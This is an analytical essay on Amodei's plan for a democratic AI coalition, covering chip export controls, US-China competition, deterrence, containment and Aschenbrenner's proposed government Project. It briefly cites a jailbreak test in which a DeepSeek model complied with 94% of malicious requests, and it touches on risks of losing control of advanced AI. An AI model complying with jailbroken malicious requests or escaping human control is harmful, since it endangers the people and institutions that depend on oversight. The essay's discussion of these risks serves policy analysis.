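Anthropic could do very little of this itself. It can scale quickly, and it can refuse to sell its own models, as it did in September 2025 when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership. The other steps require governments. Even denying China chips, which involves no threat to the Chinese buyer, depends on the US government compelling American companies by law, because Nvidia would like to sell its chips to China and faces penalties if it does so without permission.

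While the coalition is building its lead, it withholds chips without asking for anything, so it makes no threat. At the end, it proposes to restore supply if China gives up the contest. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, so this proposal would have been a threat on Nozick's baseline if Washington had made it that year. By 2026 the expected course of events is arguably that China gets none of the best chips, so the same proposal looks more like an offer. By this test, the proposal becomes less coercive the longer the denial lasts, which seems a good reason not to rely on the test alone.

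The promise that a rival will "not fight a superior foe" is harder to read as an offer. It might mean only that a government that gives up its ambitions will never start a war it would lose. But if the coalition would leave a peaceful holdout alone anyway, the rival doesn't need to join to avoid a fight. The promise gives the rival a reason to join only if it thinks refusing makes a fight more likely.

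### The figures behind chip denial

Anthropic made its case for denying rivals chips in *2028*, published in May 2026. The paper describes one future in which American developers are far ahead and another in which Chinese developers are almost level, and attributes the difference largely to computing power. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study estimates that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That ratio is lower than Huawei's 4% would suggest, presumably because China also has other chipmakers and a stock of foreign chips, and because Nvidia sells worldwide.

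China cannot easily make up the shortfall because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the most difficult parts of the supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's best chips, and American and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory they use. Amodei needs a coalition because American law alone does not control all these suppliers, and one uncooperative government could open a large gap. China's claim to Taiwan is a weakness in a plan whose first step is to secure the supply chain.

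Anthropic thinks its policies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a country with one-eleventh of the leader's computing power needs 18 to 21 months to reach the leader's current level (log 11 divided by log 5 or log 4, in years). This assumes that both sides use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to training.

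Chips also determine how many copies of a finished model a country can run. Amodei imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. A rival with an equally good model and one-eleventh of the computing power could run about 9 million in total. Stealing the model would not close that gap, so denying rivals chips is more robust than only protecting secrets.

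The actual lead is much shorter than the calculation suggests. At the start of December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. By the same arithmetic, a three-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage in computing power of only about 1.5 to 1. Anthropic blames three leaks:

- **Smuggling.** Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips.
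- **Offshore data centers.** Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The chips never entered China, and export law did not cover remote access to them.
- **Distillation.** This means training a model on a rival model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, which lets them copy abilities without paying for the research.

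Anthropic also credits China's engineers, whom it calls world-class. They and the published research they build on would remain even if Washington closed every loophole. If leaks explain most of the gap between the calculated 18 months and the three months seen in practice, stopping them should lengthen the American lead noticeably within a year or two. If talent and open research explain it, stopping the leaks will lengthen the lead much less than Anthropic expects, although China would still be able to run fewer copies of its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions, since Chinese models compete with its own on price.

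### US export controls in December 2026

The US government has since moved to close the offshore route. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). It took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers now need a license to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying company with an American parent. The Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that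 buyers in those countries will divert the chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, so it is too early to see any effect on Chinese models. But AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

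The rule carries out the part of Amodei's plan that denies chips to rivals, but not the part about sharing. Brazil and Indonesia are two of the world's largest democracies and obvious candidates for a coalition, yet a Brazilian company now needs a license for chips that an American company in Brazil can import without one. The rule also coerces companies in third countries, whether or not it counts as coercing China. A data center in Malaysia, for example, has to turn away large Chinese customers or risk losing its American chips and facing penalties.

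American policy on direct sales has been less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A few days earlier, Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, had complained that the Biden administration was not decisive or quick enough in protecting the American lead. In January Amodei told an audience at Davos that selling AI chips to China would be a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Harvey's *Anthropic CEO* (2026). The November rule followed disagreements within the administration and came out in the week of Trump's visit to China. Officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*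 (2026).

### Altman's coalition of July 2024

Sam Altman had called for a similar coalition almost three months before Amodei's essay. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed, he wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to expand their power, with "no third option". He wanted a US-led coalition to protect its models from theft, build many more data centers and power plants, agree on rules for exports and foreign investment, and develop international norms. The day before the op-ed ran, he told Axios (2024) that he was not seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

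Altman relies more on incentives than Amodei does. He suggests an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they commit to "democratic AI protocols". He asks for clarity on export controls rather than tighter limits, and he does not mention military superiority. He also wants a continuing dialogue with China. His proposal to give developers in friendly countries access to open-source models would make it harder to keep AI from rivals, because anyone in an unfriendly country could download the models too. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* notes that he has kept making the argument before Congress, while Anthropic takes the harder line on chips.

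The op-ed also narrows the promise in OpenAI's Charter, under which OpenAI would help any careful, value-aligned project in any country. If the only choice is between democratic and authoritarian AI, a project under Chinese jurisdiction could hardly qualify, however careful its researchers were.

### Winning a race to something nobody controls

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, attacked the entente within a week of Amodei's essay. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either one builds uncontrollable AI, even if the first to do so is a democratic coalition.

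The argument depends on how likely developers are to lose control of AI. Amodei takes that danger seriously but is also very worried about permanent dictatorship, and a commenter on Tegmark's post called the balance between the two the crux. Suppose, using invented figures, that without an entente there is a 10% chance of losing control and, if that does not happen, a 50% chance of lasting authoritarian rule. The chance of one disaster or the other is then 55%. If the entente halves the risk of authoritarian rule, it reduces this total as long as the chance of losing control stays below 40%. But if the risk of authoritarian rule was only 10% to begin with, halving it helps much less, and the entente does more harm than good once it raises the chance of losing control from 10% to about 15%. These calculations treat the two disasters as equally bad. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse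 than dictatorship, which might one day end, should accept an even smaller increase in the chance of losing control.

Anthropic answers that a close race is more dangerous. It argues that if Chinese developers are only a few months behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A long lead would relieve that pressure. This is a good argument for blocking chips but not for scaling quickly, and Amodei's 2024 plan includes both. A coalition could use the extra months to work on safety, but if it used them to go faster, Tegmark's objection would stand. Amodei doesn't specify which in his two paragraphs on the entente, although his 2026 essay proposes mandatory safety tests and a government power to block dangerous models.

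Tegmark would have each country allow "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and forbid AGI until its developers can guarantee its safety. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, just as they forbid unsafe drugs and aircraft. That seems optimistic for a technology with such military value, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat as well. His alternative would also still involve coercion, though of smaller countries rather than China. He expects that once both powers had adopted standards, they would have an incentive for "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit".

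### Whether denial speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

Another common objection is that China will build its own chip industry faster if it cannot buy American chips, and end up beyond the coalition's influence. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programs, such as Made in China 2025, years before the export controls, and that China's chipmakers are still far behind. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the effort to replace them.

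The early start does show that Beijing wanted independence anyway, but Chinese companies did not necessarily want it. They had been buying Nvidia's chips because they were better, and the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for. Huawei's falling share does not prove failure either. If Nvidia's output of computing power triples in a year while Huawei's share drops from 4% to 2%, Huawei's output still grows by half.

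How much this matters depends on timing. If the decisive period is the next two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to affect it, and denial is worth its drawbacks. If powerful AI takes much longer, the coalition will have helped create a competitor that it can no longer influence by withholding anything. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two if current trends continue, so his position is at least consistent with his forecast.

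Some critics expect a shortage of chips to push Chinese developers toward more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need chips, so the side with more computing power should find more such methods. That is plausible for methods that stay secret, but when a developer publishes a method, as Chinese developers often do, the other side gets it too.

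### How the plan looks from China

Chinese leaders saw American policy as containment before Amodei wrote about it. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is now a scholar at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the two countries were harming the cooperation needed to manage AI's risks. On her reading, a policy meant to make AI safer also makes its risks harder to manage.

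Anthropic says that it respects the Chinese people, hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It expects those talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. It discounts Chinese claims that export controls are futile, saying that they come mainly from officials and state media trying to influence American policy, while executives at Chinese AI companies openly complain about the chip shortage. The executives' complaints are good evidence that the controls work, but they don't show that Beijing will respond by cooperating. The shortage could instead persuade Beijing that the United States wants to keep China weak.

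The entry conditions make this worse. A Chinese official would read that China can share in the benefits once it gives up competing and dismantles its surveillance of its own citizens. The party probably regards that surveillance as necessary to its survival, so it would see the bargain as a demand for regime change. It may also see American AI as a weapon, whatever Anthropic intends. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to a side still sharpening its swords after its opponent had mounted a Gatling gun. Two months later, Amodei used almost the same image to explain why democracies should be ahead.

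### Who counts as a democracy

Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country meets the coalition's standards. The United States would have the most influence, because it designs the best chips and has the leading AI companies, but it does not meet all the standards itself. In the same essay, Amodei complains that American law lets the government buy citizens' data from private companies and analyze it in bulk, and he asks for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The United States would have to change its laws before joining if the safeguards were a strict condition of entry. Countries that joined later could fairly call the standards a pretext if the safeguards applied only to them.

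Business deals have already made the boundary between the coalition and autocracies less clear. OpenAI is helping to build a large data center in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Both arrangements might fit Amodei's provision for countries that are "less naturally aligned", but neither country had to accept anything like his safeguards against repression. A coalition that needs capital, energy and chip factories will often be tempted to admit autocracies that can help supply them and exclude only the ones it fears.

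*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to the whole approach. It criticizes Amodei for treating countries as competitors when they should work through international institutions, and for never mentioning the United Nations. The UN would give the standards a legitimacy that a club of American allies lacks. However, China and Russia can veto any binding measure in the Security Council, so a UN body could not impose conditions on either of them. A coalition can act without their consent, which is its main practical advantage but also makes it coercive.

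## What a coalition with the strongest AI would do to its adversaries

Chip controls and new members would give Amodei's coalition a lead over its adversaries, above all China. Amodei wrote about how to use such a lead in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that appeared on January 26, 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* described in May what the company thinks a long lead would achieve. Anthropic would supply some of the AI in these plans, but armies, intelligence services and diplomats would use it.

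### Why Amodei thinks defense requires comparable AI

Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in a data center around 2027 and act ten times as fast as everyone else. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had anything similar, he thinks fighting it would be like a war between mice and humans. The military could build swarms of autonomous drones, break into any computer, work out who opposes the government, and persuade people to be loyal to it. It would also have a superb strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

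Amodei doubts that a country facing such an opponent could safely rely on its nuclear weapons. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over through surveillance and propaganda alone, giving its victim no clear reason to launch. Or it might use drones and bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war over them.

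Disarming a nuclear power is harder than this list suggests. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. A cyberattack on the command system might disable every warhead at once, but the attacker could hardly test it in advance. Amodei grants that the deterrent may hold but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. Experts have not settled the matter. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive tools in more hands.

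Countries could also fight drones with drones, patch their software and teach people to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these defenses will work only with AI about as good and as numerous as the attacker's. He is probably right about drone combat and other contests in which each side keeps responding to the other. Other defenses keep working after the attacker gets better AI. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025, and those bugs stay fixed. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, adds in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that many of the developers' systems were already fairly secure. A defender can probably be some months behind in cybersecurity and still protect itself if it uses the time well.

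Amodei's last premise is that a lead may compound, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. This is only partly right, because the gap in capability can widen while the gap in time stays the same. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead and, over the next 18 months, AI steadily makes its research ten times as fast. The lead grows from 18 months of progress at the old speed to about 70. But if the follower's own AI speeds up its research in the same way, the follower still reaches each level of capability 18 months after the leader.

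A lead can grow only if the leader has something its rival can't get, which Anthropic expects to be more chips for experiments. Even a lead that doesn't grow could become permanent if the leader used it to do something its rival couldn't undo.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei largely treats the geniuses' abilities as fixed. Mowshowitz expects them to start by improving AI further. If he is right, the follower could face something much stronger than 50 million geniuses, which the leader could also find much harder to control.

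### From matching autocracies to containing them

Amodei concludes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He wants democracies to use AI to defend countries under attack, such as Ukraine, and to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He writes that if the coalition had the strongest AI, it could go beyond defending itself against autocracies and "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

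By Amodei's account of defense, a coalition would only need to match autocracies to resist them. He wants it to be stronger than they are because a balance of power would leave each government free to repress its own people, and the world might divide into permanent blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

He also thinks a balance could be unstable. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that two sides with similar AI might each believe they had a 90% chance of winning. In the standard bargaining model of war, two sides can find a settlement they both prefer to fighting unless their combined overconfidence exceeds their combined losses from the war. Here the two estimates add up to 180%, which is 80 points too many, so peace is safe only if the combined losses would exceed 80% of the value of what they are fighting over. Losses in a nuclear war would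 exceed that, but losses in a war of cyberattacks and drones might not.

The diplomat George Kennan proposed "containment", the American policy toward the Soviet Union after the Second World War, to stop Soviet expansion and wait for the system to mellow or break up. Amodei's version is more ambitious, because limiting a government's abuse of its own citizens takes more than stopping it from expanding. The coalition would have to sabotage surveillance systems, help people evade them, or threaten the government with something it fears more than losing those systems.

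These are the most coercive passages in Amodei's plans. Threatening a government to make it give up surveillance is plainly coercion. Disrupting the government from inside is closer to what Schelling called brute force, since sabotage can work whether or not the government gives in. Deterring an attack also relies on a threat, but most people accept it as self-defense.

In every case, the coercer is a state or group of states. Companies supply the AI, as Anthropic does by selling to American and allied defense and intelligence agencies. Amodei worries about coercion mainly against domestic targets. He warns early in the essay that regulation can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks", and adds that the skeptics might be right.

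### Two scenarios for 2028

The table sets out the two versions of 2028 that Anthropic's paper contrasts.

| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies secure their networks first | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure |
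| World market | American AI is the backbone of the world economy | Cheaper Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
| Rules | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

With a lead this long, if American companies released models in 2028 that were as big an advance as Mythos Preview, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so the competition in models looks more like the second scenario.

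Ding objects that Anthropic offers a false choice, because Chinese models could be almost as good as American ones without China gaining more from them. He notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. The two countries' AI industries are also harder to separate than the scenarios suggest, since the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

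In the paper, Anthropic expects a continuing contest, rather than a race with a finish line, over the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and each country's ability to stay stable while AI changes its economy. In the interview, Amodei expected one or a few critical moments when AI would give a country a large advantage, for example by letting it see into every computer that lacks an equivalent defense. These views differ a little, but they are compatible if the contest never ends and some months matter far more than others. In that case, much of a lead's value depends on whether it covers one of those moments, and nobody knows when they will come.

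### What a year or two would buy

Anthropic says that a long lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI. A year or two is very little time to agree on international rules. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for about four years, but its 1946 proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

Rules for the coalition's own companies are more realistic. In his January essay, Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully while still comfortably beating autocracies. In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. But a coalition that is 18 months ahead and wants to stay at least 12 months ahead can lose only six months of its lead. It would lose them in a year and a half if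 it worked at two-thirds of its rival's speed.

The paper also calls an overwhelming AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression", without specifying what the coalition would threaten to do. To be deterred, an adversary has to know about a threat and believe it. Cyberweapons are awkward deterrents because demonstrating one helps the target fix the weakness it exploits. A large stock of drones would be more visible, but building it takes factories as well as AI.

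Anthropic expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It writes of incentives for cooperation, which could be offers or threats. Beijing's response would depend on whether it expects the lead to shrink or grow. If it expects to catch up, it should stall, because its bargaining position would improve with time. If it expects to fall further behind, it should settle early, but then the coalition has a reason to wait for better terms. Any agreement would also have to last after China caught up, so it would need inspections or some other check that didn't depend on the coalition's leverage.

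The last benefit is better talks about AI safety. Anthropic notes that safety practices are weaker in China than in the United States. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese models are less safe, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make them safer. A developer that is further behind may skip more safety work to catch up.

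Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. When teams in the model keep their progress private, more competitors increase the danger at low capability but reduce it at higher capability. This result is about the number of competitors, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of the lead. His stronger point is that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China, which could be a problem if governments later want to use the chips themselves to verify agreements.

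Beijing's public reactions have been hostile. Anthropic published its paper while President Trump was visiting China (ThePrint, *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028*, 2026). In the Chinese state press, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic wanted to slow down China's AI instead of calling for dialogue. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls. Beijing dismissed this as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026), and the Foreign Ministry joined in the criticism (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). These reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would negotiate, because a government that intends to bargain also has reason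 to complain first.

### Limits on democracies and AI companies

Amodei does not fully trust democracies with this power. He ranks democracies with competitive AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, but a government might get around those safeguards with AI tools because the tools need so few operators. He would let democracies use AI for defense in any way that does not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries."

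Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. American law may not fully prevent such surveillance. He thinks the government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could then transcribe them and infer many citizens' loyalties. He would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to stop this.

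Autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions are harder cases, because democracies may need them against autocracies. Amodei's main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which would let a handful of people run a drone army by themselves. (Anthropic's limits on military use led to a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.)

An illegal order is less likely to be carried out when it needs more people to cooperate. If each person would independently refuse with a probability of 20%, an order that needs one person goes through 80% of the time, but an order that needs five goes through 33% of the time, and one that needs 20 only about 1%. A leader can defeat this safeguard by choosing loyal people, so it helps to involve somebody the leader does not control. In June, Amodei suggested that judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch. He also proposed that anyone facing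 adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which applies his view of defense between countries to citizens and the state.

These limits mostly protect the coalition's own citizens. Amodei's rule leaves open what the coalition may do to people elsewhere, and disrupting an autocracy from inside could easily involve AI propaganda and hacking on a huge scale. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, under which some uses of surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons would count as crimes against humanity. The coalition most wants the autocracy to respect this taboo, but might break it while trying to weaken that government.

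AI companies come fourth on Amodei's list, behind undemocratic countries that host large data centers. He admits that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company. Companies have the chips, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could manipulate. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. In June he added that they need more internal separation of powers than ordinary businesses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward them.

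Critics think Amodei is too easy on his own industry. Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that he ranks AI companies fourth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The ranking is reasonable while no AI company has an army. It would be harder to defend if AI became the main source of military power, as Amodei expects, because the companies would then control most of what an army needs.

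### Turning a temporary lead into lasting security

Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Ding points out that armies took decades to adapt to electricity, whereas Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks.

Slow adoption alone does not cancel a lead, because the follower has to adopt the technology too. If the leader is L months ahead in models and needs F months to field a new system, and the follower needs G months, the leader has the system L + G − F months earlier. With an 18-month lead and equal fielding times, the leader has it 18 months earlier, however long fielding takes. But if the same leader needs 36 months to mass-produce a new drone and a rival with more factories needs 18, they finish together. A lead in models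 should therefore matter most in cyberattacks, which depend mostly on software, and least in weapons that China can build faster.

Amodei accepts that any advantage of this kind is temporary. He told Patel that "the other side is always catching up" and that taking complete control would be wrong anyway. He wants democracies to negotiate from a stronger position when countries settle, openly or implicitly, the world order after powerful AI arrives. This aim is more modest and more plausible than outclassing autocracies, but it makes lasting security depend on a negotiation for which he gives no terms, participants or means of enforcement.

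The coalition could also use its lead to build defenses that outlast the lead, such as by securing software before a rival's AI can attack it. Frelinger and Mueller would rely on such measures regardless of who is ahead. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem and the means to counter an adversary's AI weapons. A lead makes both easier because the defender sees each new capability before its opponent has it.

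### When containment would end

Coercion works only if the target knows what would make the pressure stop. Amodei doesn't say when the coalition would stop containing China, but one passage in his essay suggests that containment would have to continue until one-party rule ended. There he raises a stronger version of his position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all in an age of powerful AI, much as feudalism became unworkable after industrialization.

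When Patel challenged him on this, Amodei said he had been exploring the view and wasn't necessarily endorsing it, but that it might be right. He said that if democracies committed to overthrowing every autocracy, autocracies would react immediately and might cause instability. He hopes instead that dictatorships will become "morally obsolete", or that giving citizens their own AI will weaken dictatorships from within. He would also be willing to sell autocracies the cures that AI discovers, but not data centers. Chinese leaders would presumably welcome the cures but still see his approach as a plan to outlast them.

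The best defense of an open-ended policy is that the Cold War version worked without an end date, though it took more than four decades and the two sides agreed on arms limits long before it was over. Part of Amodei's version would end on its own, since he expects denying China chips to work for at most a few years before China makes its own.

A specific condition would still be better, because Beijing could act to meet it. Amodei came close to offering one in December. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said he would back a pause in frontier AI only if it was verifiable, global and included China. If both sides could verify a halt, the coalition would have less need to keep China behind.

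### The incentive to strike early

A coalition that may soon be able to impose its will gives its adversaries a reason to act first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. A government could also act without starting a full-scale war, for example by sabotaging data centers.

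Suppose Beijing thinks the coalition will subjugate it with probability d if it waits, and that attacking would halve that probability but start a war 30% as bad as subjugation. Attacking is then better than waiting only if d/2 is greater than 0.3, so d must exceed 60%. If d is 20%, Beijing does better to wait. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters what Chinese leaders believe the coalition will do.

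Amodei's essays could raise their estimate of that probability. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" to the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely. Clark sees a dilemma, because informing leaders about powerful AI could also make them more willing to attack. Amodei said he wanted national security professionals to read his essay, and their Chinese counterparts can read it too. By his account, AI might find submarines and blind satellites, and Beijing has as much reason as Washington to fear for its deterrent.

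There are good replies to this objection. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, summarizing the RAND study, says that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. Amodei's doubts about trying to overthrow every autocracy might also lower Beijing's estimate of d, though only a little, since he did not rule the idea out. Parity has its own danger, the mutual overconfidence he described to Patel. A clear lead reduces that danger by making it easier for both sides to agree on who would win, but it gives the weaker side more reason to attack while it still can.

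### The coalition's own domination

Amodei fears a world in which one country's military owns genius-level AI and nobody else can resist. He proposes that democracies become predominant in the same technology, so his warning applies to their coalition too. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Bauschard questions the assumption that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

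Amodei thinks arming democracies with AI is the only way to defeat autocracies, but he wants accountability and guardrails for everyone, including the "good" actors. He told Patel that he does not want the leading side to announce "we're in charge now" and would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country. Allies could restrain the coalition's strongest member by refusing to take part in a threat against China that they disapproved of.

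America's allies in the coalition probably could not do more than refuse. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, every company at the frontier is American. If only comparable AI can resist AI, as Amodei argues, then France, Japan and the other members could not resist the United States. They could rent American models, but Washington could order the companies to cut them off. Sharing chips, as Amodei proposes, would not be enough unless some allies also trained frontier models.

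## A government project that enforces a ban on rival superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AI development, win the race to superintelligence, and then stop other countries from building their own. He set this out in Situational Awareness, a 165-page series of essays he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he was a researcher. Amodei, by contrast, would leave AI development to private companies and have governments use what they build.

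Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund bet on companies that supply AI developers with memory chips, power and data centers, and that it lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026. In November it still managed more than $10 billion and held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The suppliers would profit from the government spending he predicts, but Anthropic's shareholders might lose a lot if the government took over the company, so a government project could both help and hurt his fund.

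Aschenbrenner calls the government effort the Project and presents it mainly as a forecast, writing in the chapter titled *The Project* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls the Project the only sane option and describes the later steps, from the alliance to the enforcement, as things the United States needs to do, so the plan can fairly be judged as a recommendation too. Such a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts if officials read it and start preparing for a race.

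### From separate companies to one project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and in a hurry, as it did with Covid in March 2020. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. For AI, the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. He thinks those companies will "voluntarily" merge by 2027 or 2028.

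The quotation marks around "voluntarily" are his. He imagines a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, while Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power. The quotation marks suggest that he expects some pressure on companies to join, such as the threat of losing government business or the right to sell models, and not just the offer of a generous contract.

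His main argument for government control is that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command such a weapon. A merger would also pool the American companies' chips and end the race between them, which puts any company that slows down for safety at a disadvantage. If three companies of equal size put all their chips into one training run, it would have three times the computing power. At the rate that training runs have been growing, that is worth eight to ten months of progress. Added to the current lead of about three months over China, it could stretch the American lead to roughly a year. But a single project might use a single set of methods, with no competitor to notice its mistakes.

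Secrecy matters to the plan at least as much as chips do. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that the better algorithms of Western developers might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold advantage is a lead of 17 to 20 months. But he thought China could easily steal the algorithms, because someone could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call. So he would move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site, vet them thoroughly, monitor them constantly and reduce their freedom to leave. If the law enforced that last restriction, the Project would be coercing its own staff.

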